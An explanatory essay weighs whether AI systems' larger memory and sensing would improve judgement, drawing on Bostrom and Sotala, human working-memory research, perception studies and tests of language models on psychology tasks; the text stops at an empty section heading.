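# Can AI exceed human limits of working memory and perception, and does that improve its judgement?

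## The argument and the human limits it rests on

Working memory is the small store that holds information while a person works on it during a task. People use it to add two prices in their heads, follow a long sentence, or weigh one symptom against another. Psychologists usually estimate that it holds about four items. Human perception is also limited. The eye responds to light between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres and resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and people notice far less than the eye sends to the brain.

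Computers have different limits. A machine can store a library, and engineers can connect it to sensors for radio waves, magnetic fields or the electrical activity of a heart. Some writers on artificial intelligence have concluded that machine minds will take more into account than people can, and will therefore reason and judge better. Judgement here means a diagnosis, prediction or decision that can be scored against what was true or what happened. Hardly anyone disputes that machines can store and sense more than people, but evidence has to settle whether this leads to better judgement.

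### The argument in Bostrom and Sotala

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. The research group AI Impacts reprints the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. One of the ten is storage capacity. Bostrom writes that human working memory holds no more than four or five chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that is familiar enough for memory to treat it as one item. He says better hardware will give digital minds larger working memories, which "might enable such minds to intuitively grasp complex relationships" that people can only work through by slow calculation. He adds that designers could increase the flow of data into a machine by giving it millions of sensors.

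Bostrom's claim is more careful than many retellings of it. His prediction of a larger memory is a safe one about hardware. He infers the intuitive grasp from that larger memory, and says only that it "might" follow. He claims that the sensors would bring in more data, but not that anything would understand it.

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) had made a similar case two years earlier, from a slightly different starting point. Computers were gaining power mostly by adding processors that run in parallel. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel, *n* processors make it faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). A program that is 90 per cent parallel therefore runs only about ten times faster on a thousand processors, because the remaining tenth still has to run step by step. But the same processors can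 handle a larger problem in the same time. Sotala suggests that for a mind this could amount to "something like a greater working memory equivalent", with more trains of thought running at once and more considerations entering into each decision.

Sotala goes further than Bostrom on perception. He takes up a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for a sense built to perceive computer code. People see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light because human vision extracts what stays constant while the raw signal changes. A sense for code would likewise let an AI recognise two differently written programs as the same procedure. On this account, a new sense includes both a sensor and the machinery that finds the constant feature in the data. Sotala calls the idea speculative, and he concludes that how far digital minds could realise any of these advantages is an open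 question.

More recent statements of the general case rely less on memory and perception. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, argues that physics permits minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and copy themselves. The page estimates that even if a machine needed a thousand sequential transistor operations to match each firing of a neuron, it would still be 10,000 times faster. It also describes improvements in the quality of thought, but does not break them down or mention working memory or sensors. The memory argument therefore still rests largely on what Bostrom and Sotala wrote, and on the psychology behind the figure of four or five.

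### Counting what a mind can hold

The psychology behind the argument begins with *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which brought together two kinds of experiment that seemed to give the same number. In the first, a listener hears one tone from a known set and says which it was. This is easy with a few tones, but listeners make more mistakes as the set grows, and the information in their answers levels off at about 2.5 bits per judgement. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 2.5 bits correspond to telling apart about six tones (2 to the power 2.5 is 5.7). In the second kind of experiment, people hear a list and repeat it at once, and they manage around seven items.

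Miller doubted that the two sevens had a common cause. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* recounts that he raised only cautiously the question of whether the match was more than coincidence. He cared more about the difference between bits and chunks. The limit on recall applies to chunks, and a person can pack more bits into each chunk by recoding. Someone who has learned to read the binary digits 101 as "5" remembers three digits as one chunk.

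Recoding makes the limit hard to measure, because an experimenter who counts seven recalled items does not know how many chunks they came from. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan therefore looked only at experiments in which people had little chance to group items. (Short-term memory means holding information briefly without having to change or use it.) Some of those experiments briefly show too many items to rehearse. Others make participants repeat a single word aloud while the list is presented. Another sign of the limit is that people count or recall up to about four things quickly and accurately, but slow down and make errors beyond four. Cowan found averages between three and five chunks across these methods.

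He illustrates chunking with the string "fbicbsibmirs". Someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can easily remember it as four chunks, but someone who doesn't know these American institutions would have to remember twelve separate letters, which is far too many.

Cowan also set out seven views opposed to his own, including that time rather than number limits short-term memory and that no separate short-term store exists. The debate continues. Capacity varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people held about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. When Chen and Cowan stopped participants from rehearsing, they recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list or the size of the chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* treats this as support for a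 central limit. But *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes other experiments in which recall also fell as the number of items rose, even though the number of chunks stayed the same; people sometimes fail to recall a large chunk as a whole.

The exact figure hardly matters for Bostrom's argument, because three, five and eight are all tiny compared with what a computer stores. A more difficult problem is that a single item in memory can contain very different amounts of information, as the classic study of chess players shows.

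Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested one master, one strong club player and one beginner. Each looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. On positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

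Chase and Simon proposed that the master holds no more chunks than anyone else, but that his chunks are bigger. Years of play have stored thousands of familiar configurations in his long-term memory, so working memory needs to hold only a label for each. Five labels, each standing for four or five pieces, cover a board of more than twenty. The 1973 experiment had only three players, and later studies found that strong players usually keep some advantage on random boards too, so the contrast between real and random positions is less sharp than it first appeared. The large effect on real positions is not in doubt, and the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found it earlier.

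De Groot also found, as Chase and Simon report, that chess masters did not consider more moves than weaker players or search deeper. They looked at about the same number of possibilities, perhaps fewer, but the good moves were among them. Their knowledge led to much better decisions, apparently without any more working memory slots. This does not refute Bostrom, since a machine might have both the knowledge and the extra slots, but it does mean that "four chunks" is a poor measure of how much an expert can draw on when making a decision.

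### What the eye receives and what the person notices

Expertise can also narrow what a person sees. Drew and colleagues (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83 per cent) did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

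Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. A person busy with one task fails to notice something plainly visible that is not part of it. Looking for gorillas is not part of a radiologist's job, and missing this one harmed no patient, but the effect can also hide findings that matter. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, counts five papers on the effect in radiology, and in some of these the unexpected object was clinically important, such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that spotting one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to spot a second. In the gorilla study, at least, sharper eyesight would not have helped, because light from the gorilla had already reached the retina.

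Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tried to measure this loss between the senses and behaviour. They count how many distinguishable actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist presses each key. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

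They ran the same calculation on feats of memory. A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in any of about 2^226 orders, so memorising one means taking in about 226 bits. The world record holder in 2018 inspected the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits a second. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in about 12 bits a second while inspecting it.

One cone cell in the retina can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the roughly six million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister put the ratio between the information rates of sensory input and behaviour at about a hundred million to one, and they regard it as unexplained.

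The figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since their own table runs from about 5 for choosing between responses to 30–50 for recognising objects. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit fits deliberate thought but not the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of the information a person handles. Deliberate thought is the relevant part when comparing judgements, so for that purpose the estimate holds up reasonably well against their objection.

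Zheng and Meister's figures do not show that processing information faster would produce better decisions. Naming one disease out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, which a doctor could deliver in a second at the rate they estimate. The doctor needs more time to choose which few of the many available facts should determine the answer, and may choose wrongly.

### Relating things to one another

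When an answer depends on how facts combine, a person has to consider them together as well as notice each one. Suppose that two drugs are each harmless alone but dangerous together. Someone who holds only one of them in mind at a time will never see the danger, however well they know each drug. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of items. Four items form six pairs, while twenty form 190 (in general, *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs). Groups of three increase even faster, from four to 1,140. The need to consider facts together is the best reason to think that capacity could matter to judgement, and it is probably what Bostrom meant by "complex relationships".

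Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many interacting variables people can process. Participants saw bar graphs with an incomplete description in words, which they had to complete to match the graph. They were 30 academics and graduate students from psychology and computer science, with experience of reading such data. The data were invented and covered everyday topics. For example, people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. In a three-way interaction, that dependence itself changes with a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. Higher-order interactions add further variables in the same way.

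Harder problems might be harder simply because they contain more to read, so for the main comparisons the researchers kept the number of bars and the amount of text as equal as they could. They compared two separate two-way problems, with eight bars in all, with a single three-way problem that also had eight bars. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

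The graphs accompanied the text, so people probably failed because they couldn't relate the bars to each other, not because they forgot them. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Graeme Halford passed on one comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." He also concluded that a worker who faces too many variables may fall back on a simplified version of the task, leave something out, and decide wrongly. He had fire-fighting and other high-stress work in mind. His conclusion is plausible, but the experiment measured how people read graphs, not how they make decisions at work. Whether people with larger working memories reason better is a separate question with its own evidence.

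Halford's result applies only to what a person can take in as a whole, a qualification that Bostrom's wording already contains. Statisticians do analyse five-way interactions, working one step at a time with paper and software. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether taking something in as a whole gives better answers than working it out in steps.

### Early objections

Bostrom raised the first difficulty when he wrote that it would be misleading to compare human working memory directly with a computer's RAM, the fast memory that holds whatever the machine is currently running. Early readers of the book took the point further. If working memory is like a sheet of paper beside the thinker, then people already have paper, and the machine's advantage is better integration and speed. The difference in speed is large, since a computer can read or overwrite the equivalent of a library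 in seconds, while a person would need a lifetime. But if working memory means actively relating ideas to one another, a larger store does not provide it, just as a hard disk can hold millions of documents without relating any of them.

Some of the same readers asked how much work it would take to handle more items. If a mind compares every item with every other, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so going from five items to nine raises it from 25 units to 81. If the mind must try the items in every possible order, the work grows with the factorial. Five items have 120 possible orders, nine have 362,880, and twenty have more than two billion billion. One reader suspected that this growth in work explains why human working memory is so small, but nobody has shown that.

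A computer can check every pair among quite a large number of items, because the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of items. The number of arrangements grows factorially, so no foreseeable hardware could check them all for even a few dozen items. The objection therefore doesn't affect Bostrom's claim for problems where checking pairs is enough. It does undermine the claim for problems that require a search through every arrangement, unless the machine can tell which arrangements to skip, as chess masters evidently can.

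### How a language model holds information

When Bostrom and Sotala wrote, the machine with the large working memory was hypothetical. The nearest thing to it today is the language model, an AI system trained to predict text, which can answer questions and carry out tasks. It processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A model's context is the text available to it at one step, including the user's question, any documents that came with it, and whatever the model has written so far. The context window is the largest context the model accepts. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, more than most people read in a month.

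Attention connects the parts of the text. The term has little to do with human attention, which the radiologists lacked. When the model computes the next token, it compares a numerical summary of the current position with a summary of each earlier token. Each comparison yields a weight, and the weights add up to one. If the text so far ends in "she", for example, the name of a woman three pages back may get a large weight. The model then blends the information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights, and repeats the process in many successive layers.

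In its standard form, this is the pairwise comparison described in the early objection. As predicted, doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A thousand tokens form about half a million pairs, and a million tokens form about 500 billion. Developers have either supplied the computing power for all these comparisons or found ways to approximate them.

It is less clear how much long context windows help. A model has direct access to every token in the window, while a reader on page 300 of a novel has to remember page 40, but the model may not use everything it has access to. Its attention weights must add up to one, so a relevant sentence competes with everything else in the context, and the model has to have learned in training which sentences deserve weight. Retrieval, which means finding and reproducing the relevant part of a context, is also different from reasoning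 with that part, and a model may do the first well and the second badly. Experimenters have since examined whether a context window behaves like working memory on the tests that psychologists use.

### Scoring a judgement

Showing that one judgement is better than another requires knowing the right answer, at least afterwards. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases judged correctly, but it is misleading when one answer is rare. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a doctor who tells every patient that they are healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every case of the disease.

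Medical studies therefore often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". A model gives each case a score, with higher scores for cases it rates as more likely to have the condition. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy patients score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83.

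AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every patient's score would leave it unchanged, but anyone who read the halved scores as probabilities would be badly misled. AUC also does not show at what score a doctor should act. A common alternative for forecasts stated as probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

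### Four questions for each case

Between more information and a better score, several things can go wrong, and they go wrong independently of one another. For any person or machine with more memory, more data or sharper senses, it is worth asking:

1. Can the system take the information in? An eye cannot receive radio waves, and a language model cannot read past the end of its context window.
2. Can it use the information? The radiologists looked at the gorilla, and Halford's academics had all the bars of the five-way graph to work from.
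3. Does the information bear on the question? A system with finer perception will also pick up more that is beside the point. Some of that will be shortcuts, features that predict the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the question asked. If most of the sick patients in a collection of scans came from one hospital, the make of that hospital's scanner will predict sickness, until someone buys a new scanner.
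4. Is the judgement better as a result? A system may pass the first three tests and still decide no better than before, because the extra information repeats what it already had or because the outcome is mostly luck. To find out, someone has to score the same system on the same cases, once with the information and once without it.

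## What a larger working memory does for people

If Bostrom is right that a larger working memory makes complex relationships easier to grasp, people with more of it should reason better. Psychologists have measured working memory and reasoning in the same people for decades, and those with more working memory do reason better on average. Psychologists disagree about how strong the link is and whether the extra memory causes the better reasoning.

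### How closely memory and reasoning go together

Most of this research measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. The most widely used test is Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each problem is a grid of nine figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes the pattern. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* explains that a handful of rules solve every problem, but harder problems combine several of them. The test-taker has to hold one rule in mind while trying another, and notice when to give up and start again.

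*Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?* (Kyllonen and Christal, 1990) makes the strongest claim for a link between working memory and reasoning. It reports four studies, each with between 412 and 723 American Air Force recruits. In one memory task, a computer briefly showed three letters, such as H, N and C, and then an instruction such as "add 4", which meant moving each letter four places along the alphabet to get L, R and G. Moving one letter is easy, but the recruits had to remember the letters they had already moved while working on the next.

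The correlation between working memory and reasoning was between 0.80 and 0.90, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, here 64 to 81 per cent. The two abilities were still not identical. Reasoning was more closely related to general knowledge, and working memory to how fast people process information.

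Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, pooled 86 samples and found a much weaker link between working memory and general intelligence. After adjusting for measurement error, the average correlation was 0.479, which means the two share about 23 per cent of their variation. Critics replied that this figure was too low because it averaged correlations between pairs of single tests, and each test also measures quirks of its own, such as how familiar someone is with the alphabet. Kyllonen and Christal had instead given several tests of each ability and compared only what those tests had in common. Two groups of critics who preferred that approach arrived at correlations of 0.72 and 0.85, the first from 14 sets of data on more than 3,100 young adults.

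The critics have the stronger argument about method, but the group that found a correlation of 0.72 agreed with Ackerman and colleagues that working memory and fluid intelligence are different things. At that correlation, working memory doesn't account for about half of the variation in reasoning.

Working memory is also more closely linked to reasoning when people are short of time. Adam Chuderski, whose work Scientific American describes, reviewed 26 studies and found that memory and reasoning scores were more closely correlated when people had to hurry through Raven's test. He then tested 1,377 people. Working memory accounted for all of the variation in reasoning among those given 20 minutes for the reasoning tests, but only 38 per cent among those given an hour. In a second study without time pressure, it accounted for about a third.

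Given time, people can make up for a small working memory by drawing a diagram or trying one rule after another. When Kenneth Gilhooly and colleagues read logic problems aloud, participants did worse than when the premises stayed on a screen and didn't have to be remembered. Chuderski found that people with more working memory have their clearest advantage when they must answer quickly, which fits the part of Bostrom's claim about grasping things intuitively. His result gives less support to the idea that they would reach better answers on a question they could study for a week. Chuderski also warned that longer tests partly measure tricks that people learn as they go, so the 38 per cent figure probably reflects more than one thing.

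### Whether training memory improves reasoning

These correlations can't show that a larger working memory causes better reasoning. Tests of working memory also require people to shut out distractions, and some psychologists think this control of attention explains much of the link. People who concentrate well would then score highly on tests of both memory and reasoning, and a larger working memory might add little. A more direct test is to enlarge people's working memory and see whether they reason better.

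Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, trained people's working memory with an exercise called the dual n-back. Participants hear a series of letters while watching a series of positions on a screen. In the 3-back version, they must respond whenever the current letter or position matches the one three steps earlier, so they have to keep the last three letters and positions in mind and replace the oldest each time a new one arrives. According to Medical Xpress' *Plastic brain outsmarts experts* (2008), four groups of volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day, for up to 19 days.

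The volunteers improved on tests of fluid intelligence that looked nothing like the training exercise, and Jaeggi and colleagues reported larger gains with more training. If those results held up, they would be good evidence that working memory causes reasoning ability. But the researchers allowed only 10 or 11 minutes for 18 Raven's problems, and a test with so little time draws heavily on working memory itself. When Roberto Colom and colleagues trained people and then gave them reasoning tests with ordinary time limits, they found no effect.

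Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons between trained and untrained groups from 87 publications. Immediately after training, people did reliably better on other tests of working memory. The training did not produce what psychologists call far transfer, which is improvement on quite different tasks, such as reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues concluded that the training produces short-lived, specific gains.

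Results from individual studies continued to conflict, and much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison group. Studies tend to find gains in reasoning when they compare trained volunteers with people who did nothing, but those gains largely disappear when the comparison group spends the same weeks on another activity. People who have spent weeks on an experiment may try harder on the final test. Three other meta-analyses published between 2013 and 2016 also found little or no far transfer.

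These results are stronger evidence against memory training than against Bostrom's argument. Training may teach people a better way of doing memory tests, such as grouping letters into chunks, without increasing their capacity. In that case, nobody has yet tested whether a larger capacity improves people's reasoning. An engineer, by contrast, can double a machine's actual memory. Still, a higher memory score can't be taken as a sign of better reasoning, because training raised people's scores without improving their reasoning.

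### Whether a small memory can be an advantage

In *Through a narrow window* (1995), the psychologist Yaakov Kareev suggested that a small working memory might even help with one kind of judgement, noticing that two things go together. His argument starts from the fact that people judge such relationships from the few cases they can hold in mind.

Suppose that the true correlation between how long someone sleeps and how cheerful they are the next day is 0.5, and that both follow a bell curve. The person remembers seven days. The correlation in a random set of seven days will vary and rarely be exactly 0.5. Because no correlation can be higher than 1, sets that overstate the relationship can only show values between 0.5 and 1, while sets that understate it can show values anywhere from 0.5 down to −1.

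The resulting distribution is lopsided. In a set of seven days, the most likely value is about 0.71, well above the true value, and the middle value is about 0.54. The relationship looks stronger than it is in about 54 per cent of sets. With 50 days, the most likely value falls to about 0.52, and the share of sets that overstate the relationship falls to 51 per cent. A person with a small memory will therefore often see a real relationship as stronger than it is, and may notice it sooner. Kareev's *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations* (2000) extended the analysis to yes-or-no variables and found that samples of five to nine cases were the most likely to overstate strong correlations (above 0.5).

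In a second paper, *Through a Narrow Window*, Kareev, Lieberman and Lev (1997) tested the idea in two experiments, the first with 112 participants. People with a smaller short-term memory were better at detecting a correlation. Kareev and colleagues took this as support for the theory, reasoning that these people relied on smaller samples and so saw a stronger relationship.

Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006), in *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, suggested instead that people with small working memories may just make simpler predictions, without seeing exaggerated correlations. If red envelopes contain a prize three times in four, someone who always predicts a prize is right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who looks for a pattern and predicts a prize in only three-quarters of cases is right 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Always predicting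 a prize is therefore more accurate until the odds change. When experimenters reversed the correlation partway through, people with smaller memories were at a disadvantage, which is hard to explain if they were better at detecting correlations.

Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson raised a more basic objection in 2005. According to Kareev's reply, *And yet the small-sample effect does hold*, they faulted him for considering only cases in which a correlation exists, and for ignoring how likely a correlation seen in a sample is to be real. Small samples also produce strong correlations between unrelated things. The sleep example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a true correlation of 0.5 and no correlation are equally likely before the person looks, and that the person then sees a correlation above 0.5.

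| | 7 days | 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a correlation above 0.5 if the true one is 0.5 | 54% | 51% |
| Chance of seeing one above 0.5 if there is none | 13% | about 0.01% |
| Chance that the correlation is real, once seen | 81% | over 99.9% |

The small sample gains three percentage points in the first row but produces over a thousand times as many false alarms. If only one in ten pairs were really related, a correlation above 0.5 over seven days would reflect a real relationship only about a third of the time.

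Kareev replied that the small-sample advantage survives whether or not the calculation includes these probabilities. In a sense he is right, because in simulations comparing samples of five and ten, the smaller sample did better when the observer reported only correlations that looked very strong, using a cut-off of 0.8 or 0.9. With a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7, the larger sample did better. In the sleep example, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.8 or more in about 15 per cent of seven-day samples and almost never in 50-day samples, because the correlation in a large sample is rarely so far from the true value.

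But someone with 50 days of data doesn't have to use a cut-off of 0.8. A cut-off of 0.25 would catch about 98 per cent of true correlations of 0.5, with about 4 per cent false alarms. The small memory seems better only because the large one was paired with a bad rule. Small samples also lead people to disagree. Cahan and Mor, in *The effect of working memory capacity limitations on the intuitive assessment of correlation*, point out that some people will see a given relationship as stronger than it is, and others as weaker, depending on which cases they happened to meet. *Dysfunctional implications of narrow window theory* (2007) adds that they will also disagree about which of several relationships is the strongest, which makes it harder for them to understand one another. Kareev's proposal is ingenious, but it gives a machine no reason to throw data away. At most it gives a reason to check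 that a rule learned on small samples still suits large ones.

### A man who remembered almost everything

The Russian psychologist Aleksandr Luria spent almost thirty years observing Solomon Shereshevsky, a man with an extraordinary memory whom he called S. in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). *Solomon V. Shereshevsky* (Mecacci, 2013) sketches his life. Shereshevsky was a journalist in his late twenties when his editor sent him to Luria's laboratory. He later performed on stage, where, according to The New York Review of Books, audience members gave him long lists that he repeated after one hearing with very few mistakes.

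He was much worse at seeing how the items on a list were related. A University of Southampton summary of Luria's book recounts that he memorised a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6, without noticing that the numbers were in order. Most people would remember the rule rather than the digits. When Luria asked him to pick out the names of birds from a list he had learned, he had to go through the whole list to find them. Poetry confused him because he struggled to get from a figure of speech to the abstract thought behind it.

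Shereshevsky's case can't show that too much memory ruins abstract thought. He had strong synaesthesia, a condition in which one sense sets off another, and words brought him vivid pictures whether he wanted them or not. Art of Memory's *Solomon Shereshevsky* notes that these images could distract him from what he was reading, and that he struggled to recognise faces because they seemed changeable to him. The images may have caused both his memory and his difficulties. He was also only one man, and Luria first became interested in him because of his memory, so we can't tell how many people with similar gifts think abstractly without trouble.

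Shereshevsky's gift was probably not a large working memory. Literary Hub's *The man who remembered everything and thought it was normal* describes how he placed even the dullest items in imagined stories and later followed the story back to them. That is a way of storing things for the long term, and it is little evidence of how many he could think about at once. His case does show that a person can have every number in a table available and still miss the pattern in it. Any system with extra information has to take it in and then use it, and Shereshevsky did only the first.

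### The chimpanzee and the students

The other famous example is a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) tested three mothers and their three offspring at Kyoto University. According to Plus Magazine's *Aping around numbers*, numerals between 1 and 9 flashed up on a touch screen, white squares then covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numbers. In the hardest version, five numerals stayed visible for only 210 milliseconds. The young chimpanzees did better than their mothers, and Ayumu was far more accurate than the adult humans who tried it. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

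The comparison was unfair because Ayumu had practised extensively and the humans had not. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson pointed this out in a 2010 letter to *Science*, which Collins quotes in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*. The chimpanzees had been doing around 200 trials a day, five or six days a week, on a version in which the numerals stayed on the screen until the first touch. When two people practised the 210-millisecond version, they became as accurate as Ayumu. In a separate experiment, two students overtook him by a wide margin after practice. None of the other five chimpanzees reached Ayumu's level either. Elizabeth Brannon of Duke University said in Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* that the results showed a similarity between the species more than a difference.

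Practice may not fully explain the chimpanzees' performance. Matsuzawa later reported chimpanzees getting eight numerals right 80 per cent of the time at the same speed, whereas the people who first matched Ayumu had done so with five. Even if chimpanzees do have better memory for this task, that would be weak evidence that a larger memory improves judgement. The task mostly tests short-term memory, since the player only has to remember where the numerals were and touch them in a familiar order. An animal that beat adult humans at it would still be far worse than them at the kind of problems in Raven's test.

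## Memory tests from psychology given to language models

Ayumu had to remember numerals he could no longer see, whereas a list of letters or digits stays in a language model's context until it has finished answering. Models still do worse than people on some of psychologists' memory tests, and far better on others, so working memory must involve more than storage.

### Repeating a list and reversing it

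*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared people with six open models, which anyone can download and run, on a set of tests. The researchers used a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The models ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Because small changes of wording can alter a model's score, the researchers wrote 30 versions of each prompt, combining three wordings of the instructions with ten layouts.

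Five of the tests measure working memory. In the forward digit span test, the model repeats a list of digits, and in the backward version it repeats them in reverse order. In the operation span test, it alternates between checking sums, such as whether (5 × 2) + 1 equals 8, and remembering numbers. In the reading span test, it alternates between judging whether a sentence makes sense and remembering a word given after it. The fifth test is the n-back task from the training experiments, with letters only.

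| Test | Accuracy of the six models | Accuracy of people (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 digits forward | 99–100% | about 0% |
| 15 digits backward | 0–83% | about 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 1-back | 76–99% | 98% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |

People can usually repeat about seven digits and reverse about five. The language models repeated 50 almost without error, and the researchers found no upper limit. But the models had trouble reversing lists of only 15 digits. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reversed 83 per cent of the lists correctly, and Qwen2 7B reversed none.

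The model got all 50 digits right by copying from a list it could still read, which makes the result less impressive. A person with the list in front of them would also get all 50 right, and could reverse 15 digits by reading the list from right to left. Compared with that person, the models have no advantage in storage and are clearly worse at reversing digits, which is a very simple operation.

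Larger models had higher span scores on average, but the models did not rank consistently across tests. Qwen2 7B failed every 15-digit reversal but had the best 3-back score of the six models. No single score should therefore be read as the size of a model's working memory.

### Switching rules and ignoring distractions

Working memory is one of the executive functions, the abilities that control thought. Two others are switching between rules and ignoring distractions, and in people both correlate with working memory to some extent. The same six models took a test of each.

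The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task measures how well someone switches rules. A card might show two red triangles, and the player matches it to one of four other cards by colour, shape or number. The player is told only whether each choice was right, and has to work out the rule from that. After 10 to 15 cards the rule changes without warning.

Healthy adults sort about 77 per cent of the cards correctly. Given instructions like those people receive, the six models sorted between 12 and 32 per cent correctly. In this version each rule pointed to a different card, so a player who picked one of the three rules at random every time would be right a third of the time, more often than any of the models.

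The researchers then added a strategy to the prompt, which was to keep the rule after a correct answer and change it after a wrong one. A player who always followed this strategy would get over 80 per cent right, since each change of rule would lead to about two mistakes. The best model reached 52 per cent. Accuracy also fell as the session went on, although a longer session gave the models more feedback to learn from.

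It is less clear what kind of mistake the models were making. De Langis and colleagues found that the models rarely stuck to the old rule after a change, and concluded that they had never worked out a rule. But *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, an earlier paper by the same team (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), gave the same six models a similar version of the test and counted 31 to 50 per cent of all answers as following the old rule. In both papers the models did much worse than people, and that finding is more certain than either paper's explanation for it.

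The flanker task tests whether someone can ignore distractions. The player sees a row of letters and presses one key if the middle letter is X or C, and another if it is B or V. In the row B B C B B, the outer letters match the wrong key. People still get 93 to 96 per cent of such rows right. The models were right 40 to 60 per cent of the time, about what guessing between two keys would give, although they did very well when all the letters matched the same key. The 2025 paper raises the possibility that models have trouble identifying the middle letter, in which case the task partly measures counting.

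In that paper the researchers ruled out step-by-step reasoning, because people taking these tests have to answer quickly, with little time for deliberate thought. For the 2026 paper they added reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The main two were small models, Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of the larger model DeepSeek-R1.

The models nearly solved the flanker task when they wrote out their steps. On rows with conflicting letters, the Llama model rose from 47 to 91 per cent, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters rose from 64 to 98 per cent. They often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens to do what a person does in under half a second. Reasoning gave no consistent gain on the reading span and backward digit span tests. It also helped little with card sorting, where the Llama model did not improve and Qwen3 8B reached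 53 per cent at best. Their written reasoning often ran past a limit of 30,000 tokens, included cards that had not been shown, or went against the strategy in the prompt. For instance, Qwen3 8B wrote "But maybe the rule changed?" after a correct answer.

de Langis and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in these models is executive function and not working memory. They also report that, unlike in people, a larger working memory did not go with better executive function. Six models are too few to show much about that, especially when most of them scored close to the maximum on several memory tests. Still, all six had far more storage than a person and could not follow a rule that most adults pick up within a few cards. The result counts against any version of Bostrom's argument in which a larger store is enough by itself.

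### Finding an item and reading it out

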